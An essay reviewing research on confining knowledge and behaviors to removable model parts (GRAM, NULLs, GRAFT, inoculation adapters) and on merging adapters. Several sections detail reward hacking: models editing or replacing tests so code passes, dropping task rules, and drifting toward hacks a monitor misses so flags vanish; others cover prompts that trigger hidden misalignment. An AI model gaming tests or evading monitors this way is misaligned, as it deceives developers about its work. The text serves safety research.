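GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, aims at this from the start. Roland and colleagues put a large core and several small modules, one per domain, in every MLP layer and add up their outputs:

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + … + m₄ × module₄(h)

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. On virology text, the core and the virology module both make the prediction. The module always learns from it, while the core learns from only some of the batches, half of them in the main experiments. On general text the core always learns, and in a fifth of the batches a randomly chosen module is also on and learning. This accustoms the core to working with or without the modules. (At the extreme, with a module on in every general batch, the core comes to depend on them and does badly alone.)

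These experiments measure performance by the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means the tested model's loss equals that of the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it equals the ordinary model's loss halfway through training. The results below are for a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories about 48 topics, four of which had modules.

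| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on forget data, and fine-tuning undid it almost completely. DEMix did badly at everything because it has no shared core, so each expert had to learn English from its own small share of the stories. Removed topics still score 0.77 and 0.78 because a model that has never read about aliens can predict most of the words in an alien story. The samples show the difference more clearly. Given a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound,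 GRAM with its alien module wrote about a small glowing alien. Without the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. That is roughly what a model that had never read about aliens would write, unlike the broken sentences about the oak tree.

Here too, stricter isolation lowers performance on the topics that are kept. When Roland and colleagues never let the core learn from the four topics, the removed topics scored 0.69 and the kept ones 0.88. When the core always learned from them, the scores were 0.89 and 1.04. A developer has to choose a point between these two settings before training starts.

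The number of modules seems to matter less. With 20 topics instead of four, GRAM still kept retained topics at about 0.9 and removed topics clearly lower, although the gap narrowed slightly as each module got less data.

#### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens from each of four specialist domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one with none of the specialist data and four with a single domain each. One GRAM run approximated all five using a fifth of their combined training compute. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens from a removed domain restored only about as much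 knowledge of it as the filtered models gained from the same fine-tuning, but it mostly reversed MaxEnt.

The LoRA comparison matters most for anyone hoping to keep values in adapters. Roland and colleagues pretrained a model without the four domains, froze it, and trained one adapter per domain on top. In this test the adapters matched GRAM on nearly everything. Giving GRAM modules the form of LoRA adapters while keeping GRAM's training procedure hardly changed the results, so the shape of the module matters little. With complete labels and little specialist data, the much simpler recipe of filtering first and adding adapters later may be enough. However, the base model must lack whatever the adapter is meant to hold. That is feasible for virology but much harder for honesty or flattery, which turn up in every kind of text.

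GRAM did better than LoRA when several modules were switched on at once. With all four on, its virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, even though training had never used more than one module at a time. Roland and colleagues found that adding several LoRA adapters together made performance worse in every category. Because GRAM's four modules can be switched on in any combination, one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

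Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM combines better than the LoRA adapters. Exposure to general text can't be the whole reason, because the adapters also trained on a mixture of specialist and general text. One untested possibility is that GRAM's core can learn what all four domains have in common once, while each adapter, trained alone on a frozen base, had to learn it separately. Adding the adapters together would then apply those shared changes several times.

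The other situation was incomplete labels. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model and let unlabeled text train the core and all the modules together. After GRAM's modules were deleted, the specialist domains scored 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabeled text as general. On general text, GRAM was slightly behind, at 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption is the likely explanation, though they have not tested this directly. The labels were missing at random, as in the Spanish experiment.

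#### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. As size increased, performance on the removed domains fell further behind an ordinary model's. The researchers' explanation is that a small model trained on virology text mostly improves at English, which it can learn from any text, while a large model's improvement depends more on virology itself. They also point out that in absolute terms the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

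Resistance to fine-tuning also seemed to improve with size, but the test became easier to pass because the attacker had half a million tokens at every size, while the training data grew about a hundredfold. A determined attacker would presumably use more data on a more capable model. The results for the two largest sizes also come from only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did suspiciously well on the domain it kept, which Roland and colleagues trace to a change in how they combined gradients across batches. None of this undermines the main trend, but I would want a second run before extrapolating it.

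### Millions of removable sources

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) presents NULLs, a method that handles about 6 million Wikipedia articles at once, compared with four or 20 domains for the modules above. Its 1-billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons in each MLP layer and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. Each article gets its own random selection of 100 sinks, and the rest of the pool stays off while the model reads that article. Many articles share each sink, but there are enough possible combinations for every article to have a different one.

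The separation comes from interference during training, not from a mask that blocks gradients. The shared neurons are active on every article, so other articles keep overwriting what those neurons learn about any one article. An article's sinks are active on far fewer other articles, so they are the first to learn a fact that appears only in that article. Once the sinks predict the fact, training no longer pushes the shared neurons to learn it. Facts that many articles repeat end up in the shared neurons.

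To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues turned off its sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. The model lost facts unique to the removed article but kept facts found elsewhere, much as if it had been retrained without the article. They also removed the Harry Potter books from a second model. When fine-tuned on part of the books, it relearned the rest no faster than a model never trained on them. The same fine-tuning reversed unlearning by NPO within ten steps.

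This suits a publisher who wants one article withdrawn well, but it works against anyone who wants to isolate a value. A model learns a habit such as politeness from many documents. With one set of sinks per article, the design puts anything that widespread in the shared neurons, so deleting sinks would not affect it.

### Topics, values and later training

All the language-model experiments removed topics or a language, and they measured removal by the loss on text. This measure suits virology because removing knowledge of the subject makes the words harder to predict. It would suit honesty badly, since a truthful answer and a misleading one about the same contract may differ by a single "not," and a model could shift from one to the other with hardly any change in its average loss.

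Roland and colleagues also leave open how GRAM would work with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and Ghosal and colleagues leave post-training open for NULLs. If developers fine-tune with the modules attached, the one-weight problem returns, and the core may also learn some of what the modules hold. If they detach the modules first, the modules may no longer fit the core when they are reattached. None of these experiments trained a model further with its modules attached and then deleted one, so selective rollback remains untested. Routing the later training as well might help.

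Ghosal and colleagues note that the sources a developer defines at training time determine what anyone can remove later. This limit is tolerable for virology, which people have worried about for years. But OpenAI had no evaluation aimed at sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, so it would have been unlikely to reserve neurons for it. The story experiment suggests that a developer could set aside 20 modules for foreseeable problems, but each module needs its own labels, and the next problem may be one the developer didn't foresee.

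Finally, a model that loses its virology module can answer a virology question badly or say that it doesn't know, but one that loses its honesty module still has to say something when a user asks whether the tests passed. Its answer will depend on what the core learned about honesty from the rest of its training, and a developer would have to test the remaining model to find out.

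## Confining unwanted behavior to a part that is discarded

Unwanted behavior is easier to handle than honesty in one respect, because developers don't want to keep it in the model. They can collect it in one part of the weights during training, delete that part before release, and then test the model that users will get. Most experiments of this kind take place after pretraining, and the largest are about reward hacking.

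### Why penalties can backfire

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developer did not intend. If a coding model earns a point whenever its program passes the tests, it can earn that point by writing a correct program or by editing the tests. Editing the tests is often easier, and reinforcement learning makes whatever earned the point more likely next time. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) also count GPT-4o's sycophancy and OpenAI's goblins as reward hacking.

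A developer can use a monitor, a program or second model that reads each episode (one attempt at a task), to flag hacks and deduct points for them, but monitors miss some hacks. Suppose a passing answer earns 1 point and a flag deducts 2. A model that can solve 60 percent of the problems honestly averages 0.6 points by trying. A flagged hack scores −1, but a missed hack scores 1, which is better than the honest average, so training reinforces missed hacks as soon as the model happens to try one. The flags then disappear, and the developer may conclude that the hacking has stopped.

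Wong and colleagues saw this happen in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They penalized hacks flagged by a judge model or by a detector that read the model's internal states, but most runs still ended in hacking. The pattern of a monitor's errors mattered more than their number. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as or better than real monitors, even though the simulated ones were right only 70 or 90 percent of the time and the real ones were at least as accurate before training. Random errors don't let any type of hack through reliably. Better-designed monitors also helped, and in some cases hacking stayed at its level from before training.

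*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for penalties. It trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times a trained detector's score between 0 and 1. Without a penalty, 82 to 91 percent of the passing answers were cheats. The share fell to 1 to 5 percent with λ at 2 or 10, but was still 30 percent or more with λ at 1. An honest failure receives 0, and at λ = 1 a detected cheat never receives less than that, so the model has little reason to stop cheating. These runs lasted only 120 steps, and longer training might have exposed a gap in the detector. Still, a strong penalty can evidently work if training doesn't lead the model to a blind spot in the detector.

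### How GRAFT works

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, the monitor has no effect on the reward. It only determines which weights learn from an episode. The method is called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), and it brings gradient routing, which earlier work used mainly in pretraining, to a model that already exists:

1. Freeze the base model and add two adapters, called retain and forget. Each adds a few neurons to every MLP layer, which then computes MLP(x) + retain(x) + forget(x). Both adapters contribute nothing at first.
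2. Run the model on the tasks with both adapters attached. Score each episode with the ordinary reward, and let the monitor flag the hacks it recognizes.
3. Update both adapters on the unflagged episodes. On the flagged ones, update only the forget adapter, using twice the usual gradient.
4. In parallel, run the model with the forget adapter switched off on separate tasks that offer no opportunity to hack, and update the retain adapter on those. These anchor updates train the model in the configuration that the developer will deploy.
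5. Delete the forget adapter after training.

Step 3 doubles the gradient because a flagged episode trains one adapter instead of two. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

GRAFT also leaves flagged answers out of the average reward that other answers are compared with. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each prompt several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two flagged hacks and an honest solution each earn 1, and an honest failure earns 0. The average of all four is 0.75, so the honest solution gets +0.25 and the failure −0.75. The retain adapter learns only from those two, and on balance they push it away from what it has been doing. Without the flagged answers, the average is 0.5, so the honest solution gets +0.5 and the failure −0.5.

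The adapters add neurons instead of using LoRA because the researchers found that LoRAs separated the two kinds of behavior less well. They attribute this to how two LoRAs on the same matrix combine, which gives W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If each Δ could be any matrix, the gradients for Δ₁ and Δ₂ would always be equal, so every unflagged episode would update both in the same way. Low rank weakens this effect but probably doesn't eliminate it. Roland and colleagues had found that a module's shape hardly mattered in pretraining, possibly because their modules seldom learned from the same text, whereas GRAFT's two adapters both train on every unflagged episode.

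### Countdown with an editable test

The main experiment used the environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model gets a few whole numbers and a target, and has to reach the target by arithmetic, using each number exactly once. It receives a solution file and a test file, returns both, and earns the reward if the returned solution passes the returned test. It can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule about using each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. Experimenters can check each answer against the original problem, so they know exactly which ones are hacks. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on example answers of which only 1.2 percent were hacks, and reinforcement learning then raised its hacking rate above 96 percent.

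The GRAFT experiment started from a copy of Qwen3-8B that had been fine-tuned on the same examples and hacked on 4.7 percent of episodes. The monitor flagged every test that had been replaced by one that always passes, and it flagged nothing else.

Penalizing flagged episodes eliminated the always-passing tests, but the model learned to remove the number rule instead and did so on about 26 percent of episodes. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer choosing among the methods other than GRAFT by reward and flags alone would have picked a penalized model that appeared never to hack but did so on 28 percent of episodes.

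With GRAFT, the model hacked on up to 38 percent of episodes before the deletion and on 1.6 percent afterwards, less than at the start. On a version of the task that made hacking impossible, its solve rate was about 16 points above the starting model's, on par with the best of the other methods. Routing was necessary for the low hacking rate. When both adapters learned from every episode and the researchers then deleted one, the model solved as many problems but still hacked on about 22 percent of episodes.

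The experiment gives limited evidence about hacks the monitor can't see, because the types it missed never became common, even with both adapters attached. A test that always passes already earned full reward, and without a penalty, training didn't push the model toward anything else. So GRAFT avoided teaching the model to evade the monitor, but there was little undetected hacking for the deletion to remove.

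GRAFT's lead over other methods also depended on the setup. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to hack during training and removes it afterwards. In the main experiment, models trained this way hacked more and solved fewer problems than models trained with GRAFT. But when hacks could earn reward on only half of the prompts, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures. The researchers tuned the learning rate (the step size) for GRAFT and for the penalty but not for inoculation prompting, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

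The forget adapter had learned a tendency to hack that went beyond one trick. On a different set of programming problems with a similar file layout, the model with both adapters hacked on about 40 percent of episodes, compared with 11.5 percent for the starting model. It mostly did so by writing the expected answers directly into its program, which is impossible in Countdown. Deleting the forget adapter brought the rate down to 9.9 percent. But in four of five prompt formats that were less like the training ones, the adapter made almost no difference to hacking. Deleting it in those four formats lowered performance on the task by 3 to 7 points, so the adapter also held some useful skill.

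### Undetected hacks in six toy environments

The six smaller environments, which use the 135-million-parameter model SmolLM2-135M, test undetected hacks more directly. In one, the model answers questions such as what color a banana is. A correct answer earns 1 point, and on questions about color, each of the words "indeed," "actually," "exactly" and "quite" earns another 0.1. The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed." With no intervention, the model used both "indeed" and "actually." Penalizing the flagged words taught it to say "indeed" all the time.

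GRAFT left less hacking than any other method across the six environments. Some models kept using undetectable hacks throughout training. The monitor never flagged these hacks, but deleting the forget adapter mostly removed them too. What the adapter learned from flagged episodes evidently applied to many unflagged ones. Even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the detectable hacks, GRAFT left less hacking than a penalty did, though it often performed worse on the intended task.

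These results come from anchor updates as well as routing. The toy version's anchor updates used the same hackable environment with a penalty for flagged episodes, so the retain adapter got some training against the monitor. Without anchor updates, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two environments and below the untrained model's in a third. In Countdown, leaving them out made no significant difference. The researchers also chose environments in which penalties fail, and they don't estimate how common such environments are in practice.

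One of GRAFT's two failures occurred in an addition environment with the same four bonus words. The monitor had originally flagged only "indeed." When the researchers had it flag the other three words instead, the finished model hacked about 60 percent of the time. Few of the model's early hacks used only those three words, so the forget adapter presumably had little to learn from before both adapters learned to hack with "indeed." Which hacks the monitor can detect may therefore matter more than how many kinds it can detect.

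The other failure came in a sorting task where the model could earn reward on some prompts by copying out the unsorted list. The prompts where copying earned nothing differed only subtly from the rest, and the model ended up copying every list. Because it no longer sorted anything, training had no honest attempts to reinforce, and the retain adapter learned nothing useful. A penalty did slightly better on this task because it discouraged copying, which left some honest attempts to learn from.

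### Qwen3-32B and a request to cheat

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on records of stronger models carrying out multi-step programming tasks on a computer. Half of the records contained hacks, and the researchers labeled a random fifth of those. The labeled records trained only the forget adapter. Nearly all the others trained both adapters, even though about 44 percent of them contained hacks.

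The researchers ran the models on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that told them to find weaknesses in the grading instead of doing the work. With this prompt, the GRAFT model never hacked. The untrained model and a model trained on data with every hack removed each hacked on roughly 30 percent of tasks. GRAFT without routing hacked on about 80 percent.

GRAFT surprisingly did better than perfect filtering, which leaves no hacks to learn from. The base model's weights never changed, and on its own it obeyed the prompt fairly often, so something in the retain adapter must be stopping it. Deleting the forget adapter therefore gave a model that behaved differently from one that had never seen a hack. The researchers point out that this isn't clearly desirable, because a model that won't look for weaknesses when asked to is ignoring its instructions. Some of the models that Tang and Khanna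 trained not to deceive had a similar problem.

Without the special prompt, almost every method, including GRAFT without routing, hacked on fewer than about 5 percent of tasks. GRAFT without routing also solved more tasks than GRAFT did. The experiment used a single training run per method and only 99 tasks, so it provides only limited evidence about ordinary use.

It isn't clear why GRAFT works on hacks that nobody flagged. The researchers suggest three possible reasons:

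- The model may be earning so much from flagged hacks that it doesn't explore others. This fits Countdown but can't apply to supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed.
- With the forget adapter attached, unflagged hacks may already be likely, which leaves little for the retain adapter to learn from them.
- The forget adapter may absorb most of the learning from unflagged hacks, as reserved neurons seem to do in pretraining. But exploratory runs in the toy environments didn't show the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

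All of these experiments ended with the deletion, so they don't show whether hacking would return after more training, a test that most unlearning methods failed. Deletion also doesn't remove any tendency to hack that the frozen base model already had.

### Separating the two kinds of learning without labels

GRAFT needs a monitor, though it can work with a weak one. An independent researcher tried using a steering vector instead. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to solve programming problems in an environment where it could overwrite the function that graded it. To make the vector, the researcher ran the model on about 20 pairs of hacked and clean solutions, recorded its internal states, and took the average difference between the two kinds of solution.

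The researcher first tried using the vector as the monitor, but on answers the model had written itself, no vector made without labels was precise enough to choose which episodes to route. The method had seemed to work perfectly in the early batches because, to save time, the researcher had added ready-made hacks from another source. Any vector that separated those hacks from the model's own writing could sort the episodes, and even one made from vampires and werewolves worked equally well.

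The second idea was to drop the monitor and give two LoRA adapters different starting points, one along the hacking direction and the other along the opposite direction. Both then learned from every episode. If hacking is easier to learn in the adapter that starts along the hacking direction, the two kinds of learning should separate without any routing. With both adapters attached, the model hacked on 52.9 percent of test episodes. Deleting the one that started along the hacking direction cut this to 19.5 percent.

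It's unclear how much of that reduction came from the starting direction. In a control run with the directions reversed, the model that remained after the deletion hacked on 22 percent of episodes. With only 32 test prompts and runs of 30 training steps, the gap between 19.5 and 22 percent could easily be chance. Deleting either half of what a model has just learned may reduce hacking. The method is worth pursuing because it might work on hacks that no monitor has been built to find, but the evidence so far is thin.

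### Training the discarded part first

GRAFT's forget adapter learns the bad behavior in the same run that trains the rest. Inoculation methods instead supply the bad behavior from the outset, so that training adds less of it to the weights. The best known method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to misbehave, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant," to every training example, and the developer removes the instruction after training. With the instruction present, the model already assigns bad answers a higher probability, so the loss on them is lower and training changes the weights less. Preventative steering similarly adds a steering vector for the bad trait to the model's internal states during training and leaves it out afterwards.

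Riché, Tan and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk put the bad trait in a LoRA instead (*Inoculation Adapters*, 2026). They first train this LoRA, the inoculation adapter, on examples that show only the bad trait. They then freeze it and train a second LoRA, the task adapter, beside it on data that contain both the bad trait and a wanted one. Finally, they detach the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with only the task adapter.

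In the one-weight model, the second stage learned only what the first had left missing, so removing the first left the weight far short of the target. This is the main obstacle to selective rollback when the first stage was a mistake and the second was worth keeping. Inoculation might work because of the same effect. If the target represents a bad trait in the training data, the developer wants the second stage to learn as little of it as possible.

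Unlike GRAFT, this method doesn't need anyone to flag examples in the task data, but the developer has to know in advance which trait to expect and have examples of it. Those examples can be quite different from the task data. In one setup, Riché and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without developing emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow training on one narrow kind of bad example. They trained the inoculation adapter on ordinary chat questions with answers rewritten to be egregiously harmful. The adapter suppressed misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model answered in French about as often.

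#### Nine setups and two gated versions

Riché and colleagues compared methods in nine such setups, using models from five families and unwanted traits that included sycophancy, hate speech and a poetic style. On average, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly, but the model also learned less of the wanted trait than with inoculation prompting or preventative steering. This may be partly because the task adapter learns the wanted trait while the inoculation adapter is attached, and so comes to depend on that adapter. The same kind of dependence would undermine selective rollback.

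Two gated versions try to reduce that loss. The first multiplies each of the inoculation adapter's internal directions by a number between 0 and 1:

contribution = B(g(x) ⊙ Ax)

Here g(x) is the list of numbers, which a small added network computes for each token, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This lets training turn the bad trait down on tokens where it doesn't help. The second version also multiplies the task adapter's directions by 1 − g(x), so that one adapter's influence grows as the other's shrinks. No version was best at both preserving the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The first preserved about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering did and suppressed more of the unwanted one. The second preserved about as much of the wanted trait as training with no protection and suppressed the unwanted one about as much as preventative steering did.

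These are averages with wide intervals, and the results varied greatly between setups. Riché and colleagues say they can't tell how much better their adapters are than the best alternatives. They also designed three of the nine setups so that a prompt could not bring out the bad trait, which puts inoculation prompting at a disadvantage. But in four setups they reported the best of several variants for the competing prompts and steering vectors, while they used the first inoculation adapter they trained.

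The control experiments are more convincing than the ranking. A frozen adapter of the same size with random weights gave no protection, and one trained on an unrelated bad trait gave less protection than one trained on the target trait. So the protection depends on the trait in the adapter, not just on having a frozen adapter.

In two of the difficult setups, inoculation adapters at least partly suppressed an unwanted trait that a prompt couldn't. In one, the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher that the model could not use on request. With an inoculation adapter for the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training. In the other, the unwanted trait was sycophancy, and the model, Gemma-2-27B, had not been trained to follow instructions. Only the three kinds of inoculation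 adapter reduced the sycophancy, and none eliminated it.

GRAFT removed hacking more effectively than an inoculation adapter in the Qwen3-32B experiment. Both methods used the same labeled records, so the advantage probably comes from letting the forget adapter keep learning alongside GRAFT's other adapter. Riché and colleagues have not tested their method in reinforcement learning, where an attached bad trait could lead the model to practice the wrong things.

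### Misalignment behind contextual triggers

A low rate of bad behavior after any of these methods may mean only that the test prompts were too ordinary. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary chat and programs with hidden security flaws. On standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers were misaligned, even when 90 percent of the training data were insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python text, 22 percent of answers were misaligned after training on 20 percent insecure code, and 25 percent after training on 90 percent. Neither the questions nor the misaligned answers were about programming, but the requested format resembled the training data.

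Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. This worked much better. The Python format still led to more misaligned answers than the standard questions did, but only 0.41 percent of answers with that format were misaligned.

The results for inoculation prompting are more worrying because Anthropic has begun to use it in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all requested in a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31 percent of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Most of the resulting models never or almost never claimed to be Hitler when asked without the instruction, but did so nearly every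 time when it was included. They also claimed to be Hitler at substantial rates when given the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters," which suggests that they had learned to react to the wording more than to its meaning.

However, the triggers were inconsistent. Some prompts had no effect on one model and a strong effect on another that differed only in its random seed. For models trained with a different inoculation prompt, only near copies of that prompt worked as triggers. Misalignment was less common when models trained on their own answers, or on answers that included written reasoning. Anthropic's training has both features, so the problem may be smaller there, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

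Prompts can still bring out the unwanted behavior when the inoculation is moved to an earlier stage of training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ties bad behavior to an invented word during midtraining, before the fine-tuning that would cause misalignment. After the fine-tuning, a system prompt containing that word raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. Prompts that negated the word or used an English synonym often raised the score too.

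An inoculation adapter should be less prone to this, because it is a set of weights rather than an instruction that a user's prompt might resemble. Riché and colleagues tested this in three setups, using system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its key words or mentioned the subject of the training data. After inoculation prompting, all four kinds of prompt brought the unwanted trait back. After plain inoculation adapters, none raised it above its level in the original model. With the first gated version, prompts triggered the trait weakly in one setup. With the second, they triggered it clearly in two, though still less strongly than after inoculation prompting. The gates that preserved more of the wanted trait therefore lost some of this protection.

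An automated auditor searched for other triggers in two of the setups. In the models trained with the plain adapter or the first gated version, it found none beyond what the original models already showed. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence, since a search can miss triggers. Their models still showed the bad trait when a prompt asked for it outright, and did so more than models trained on clean data. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning undid some of the models' earlier training to refuse, which no adapter was protecting.

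## What happens when adapters are combined

Developers remove an inoculation adapter before release, but a developer who keeps honesty, refusal and even-handedness in three separate adapters would leave all three attached and want each to keep working as it did in its own tests. Each layer computes Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x + B₃A₃x, so the adapters' weights add exactly. Their effects on behavior might not, because the network applies a nonlinear step to that sum and passes the result to the next layer.

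### Two adapters and one neuron

Take a neuron with two inputs that computes

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 1)

In the base model, both weights are 0. One adapter raises w₁ to 0.6 and the other raises w₂ to 0.6. The updates, (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), are orthogonal and change different weights. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, either adapter alone brings the sum to 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the neuron outputs 0, as it does in the base model. With both attached, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so the neuron outputs 0.2.

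Suppose x₁ is high when the user seems upset, x₂ is high when the user has stated an opinion, and the neuron pushes the model toward agreeing. If neither input exceeds 1, neither adapter can switch the neuron on by itself, so testing the adapters separately won't reveal the resulting flattery, however many prompts are used. The fault is also hard to trace because removing either adapter stops the flattery, so an auditor who removes them one at a time will find each responsible.

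For small updates, there is a formula for how much two adapters interact. *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026), which adds two LoRAs together in one model, expands the loss as

loss(W + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≈ loss(W + Δ₁) + loss(W + Δ₂) − loss(W) + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. The last term is the whole interaction between the updates. Ordinary orthogonality makes this term zero only if H has the same curvature in every direction, so the paper presents its measurements of near-orthogonality as an estimate, not a proof. In the earlier example of (1 + a)(1 + b), the updates are orthogonal because a and b belong to different weights, but they still interact through the term ab.

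Even this formula fails for the neuron, which is switched off in the base model. Small changes to its weights have no effect, so every second derivative is zero and the formula predicts no interaction. Weight disentanglement, the condition under which task vectors combine without side effects, would rule out the neuron, but ordinary adapter training does nothing to enforce this condition.

### How the effects pass through later layers

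Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. An adapter's weights in layer 20 were trained on the internal states that its own changes in layers 1 to 19 produced. Attaching a second adapter changes those states, so layer 20 receives inputs that did not occur in either adapter's training.

Buzzega, Salami and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges*, call this merging covariate shift. They merged CLIP image encoders fine-tuned on eight classification tasks and compared each layer's inputs before and after the merging of the layers below it. The mismatch appeared in every layer, rose sharply with depth, and was worse in the larger of two models. (Their measure isn't scaled to the size of the internal states, which may account for some of that difference.)

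Their remedy merges the layers in order, starting with the first. After merging each layer, it recomputes the inputs the next layer will receive and fits that layer's merged weights to them. This improves accuracy but can't remove the error, because a single matrix generally can't reproduce what eight different matrices did on eight kinds of input. It also makes each adapter's share of the merged matrix depend on sample data from the other tasks, so an auditor can no longer remove an adapter by subtracting its original BA.

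### Forms of conflict that an engineer can measure

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, list the ways in which a merge can go wrong, each with a quantity to compute. The main ones are:

- Cancellation: the two updates to a layer point in partly opposite directions, so their sum loses some of what each one did. They treat a cosine below −0.2 as a warning.
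- Over-amplification: the updates point the same way, so the merged model moves about twice as far as either adapter meant it to. The warning level is a cosine above 0.7.
- Sign conflict: one adapter raises a particular weight and the other lowers it.
- Shared subspaces: the A matrices of the two adapters respond to the same input directions, and a merged update of the same rank can't serve both tasks. The damage is greater where the overlap falls on weights to which the loss is very sensitive.
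- Shifted activations: one adapter changes the model's internal states on the other's inputs, even though the two updates look nearly orthogonal.

Adapters can harm each other unequally. For example, a refusal adapter may damage mathematics more than the mathematics adapter damages refusal, so an engineer has to measure both effects. Tang and colleagues also built a predictor that uses the first 10 percent of an adapter's training to recommend merging it, reweighting it, pruning a few layers or keeping it separate. The predictor's reported scores come from a simulator and pilot runs, so the list of conflicts is more useful for now.

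An auditor can check the first four items from the adapter files alone, without running the model. The two adapters in the neuron example would pass all four checks. They would also pass the fifth if it measured the neuron's output, since neither adapter changes that output by itself.

### TIES and DARE

The two best-known merging methods try to reduce conflict between individual weights. TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, introduced, has three steps:

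1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest entries, typically the top 20 percent, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the positive entries and the negative entries across all the task vectors, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Merge: average only the entries that have the chosen sign.

Suppose three adapters change one weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.6. The positive changes total 0.8 and the negative 0.6, so TIES averages only the positive ones, giving a merged change of +0.4. Plain averaging would give about +0.07, much smaller than any of the three changes. But TIES discards the third adapter's change to this weight, even though it was the largest.

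This makes rollback erratic. If the engineer withdraws the first adapter and merges again, the negative values outweigh the positive ones, and the merged change goes from +0.4 to −0.6. The weight moves by twice the amount the withdrawn adapter contributed, even though the other two adapters' files haven't changed.

Yadav and colleagues found that a task vector trimmed to its top 20 percent of entries performed about as well as the full one. Sign conflicts appeared even between two models and became more common as they added models. Separately fine-tuned copies of T5-Large, an older language model, averaged 88.8 percent on their tasks. Merging the copies gave 73.3 percent with task arithmetic and 76.9 percent with TIES, the best merging method they tried, which was still about 12 points below the separate copies. One model trained on all the tasks together reached 88.1 percent.

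*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE, which randomly sets each entry of a weight delta to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.001 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.01 otherwise, so its average is unchanged. When two adapters treated this way are combined, their updates overlap at a given weight only 1 percent of the time.

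Using DARE, Yu and colleagues could drop 90 percent of the entries, and 99 percent in a 70-billion-parameter model, with little loss in performance. The method works only while the entries are small. Supervised fine-tuning usually changes weights by less than 0.002, but continued pretraining can change them by around 0.03, and DARE then fails. Rescaling the remaining entries also preserves only the average of the weighted sum inside a neuron, not the average of the neuron's output. DARE complicates auditing too, because after a 90 percent drop the developer ships a random tenth of the adapter that the auditor inspected, multiplied by ten.

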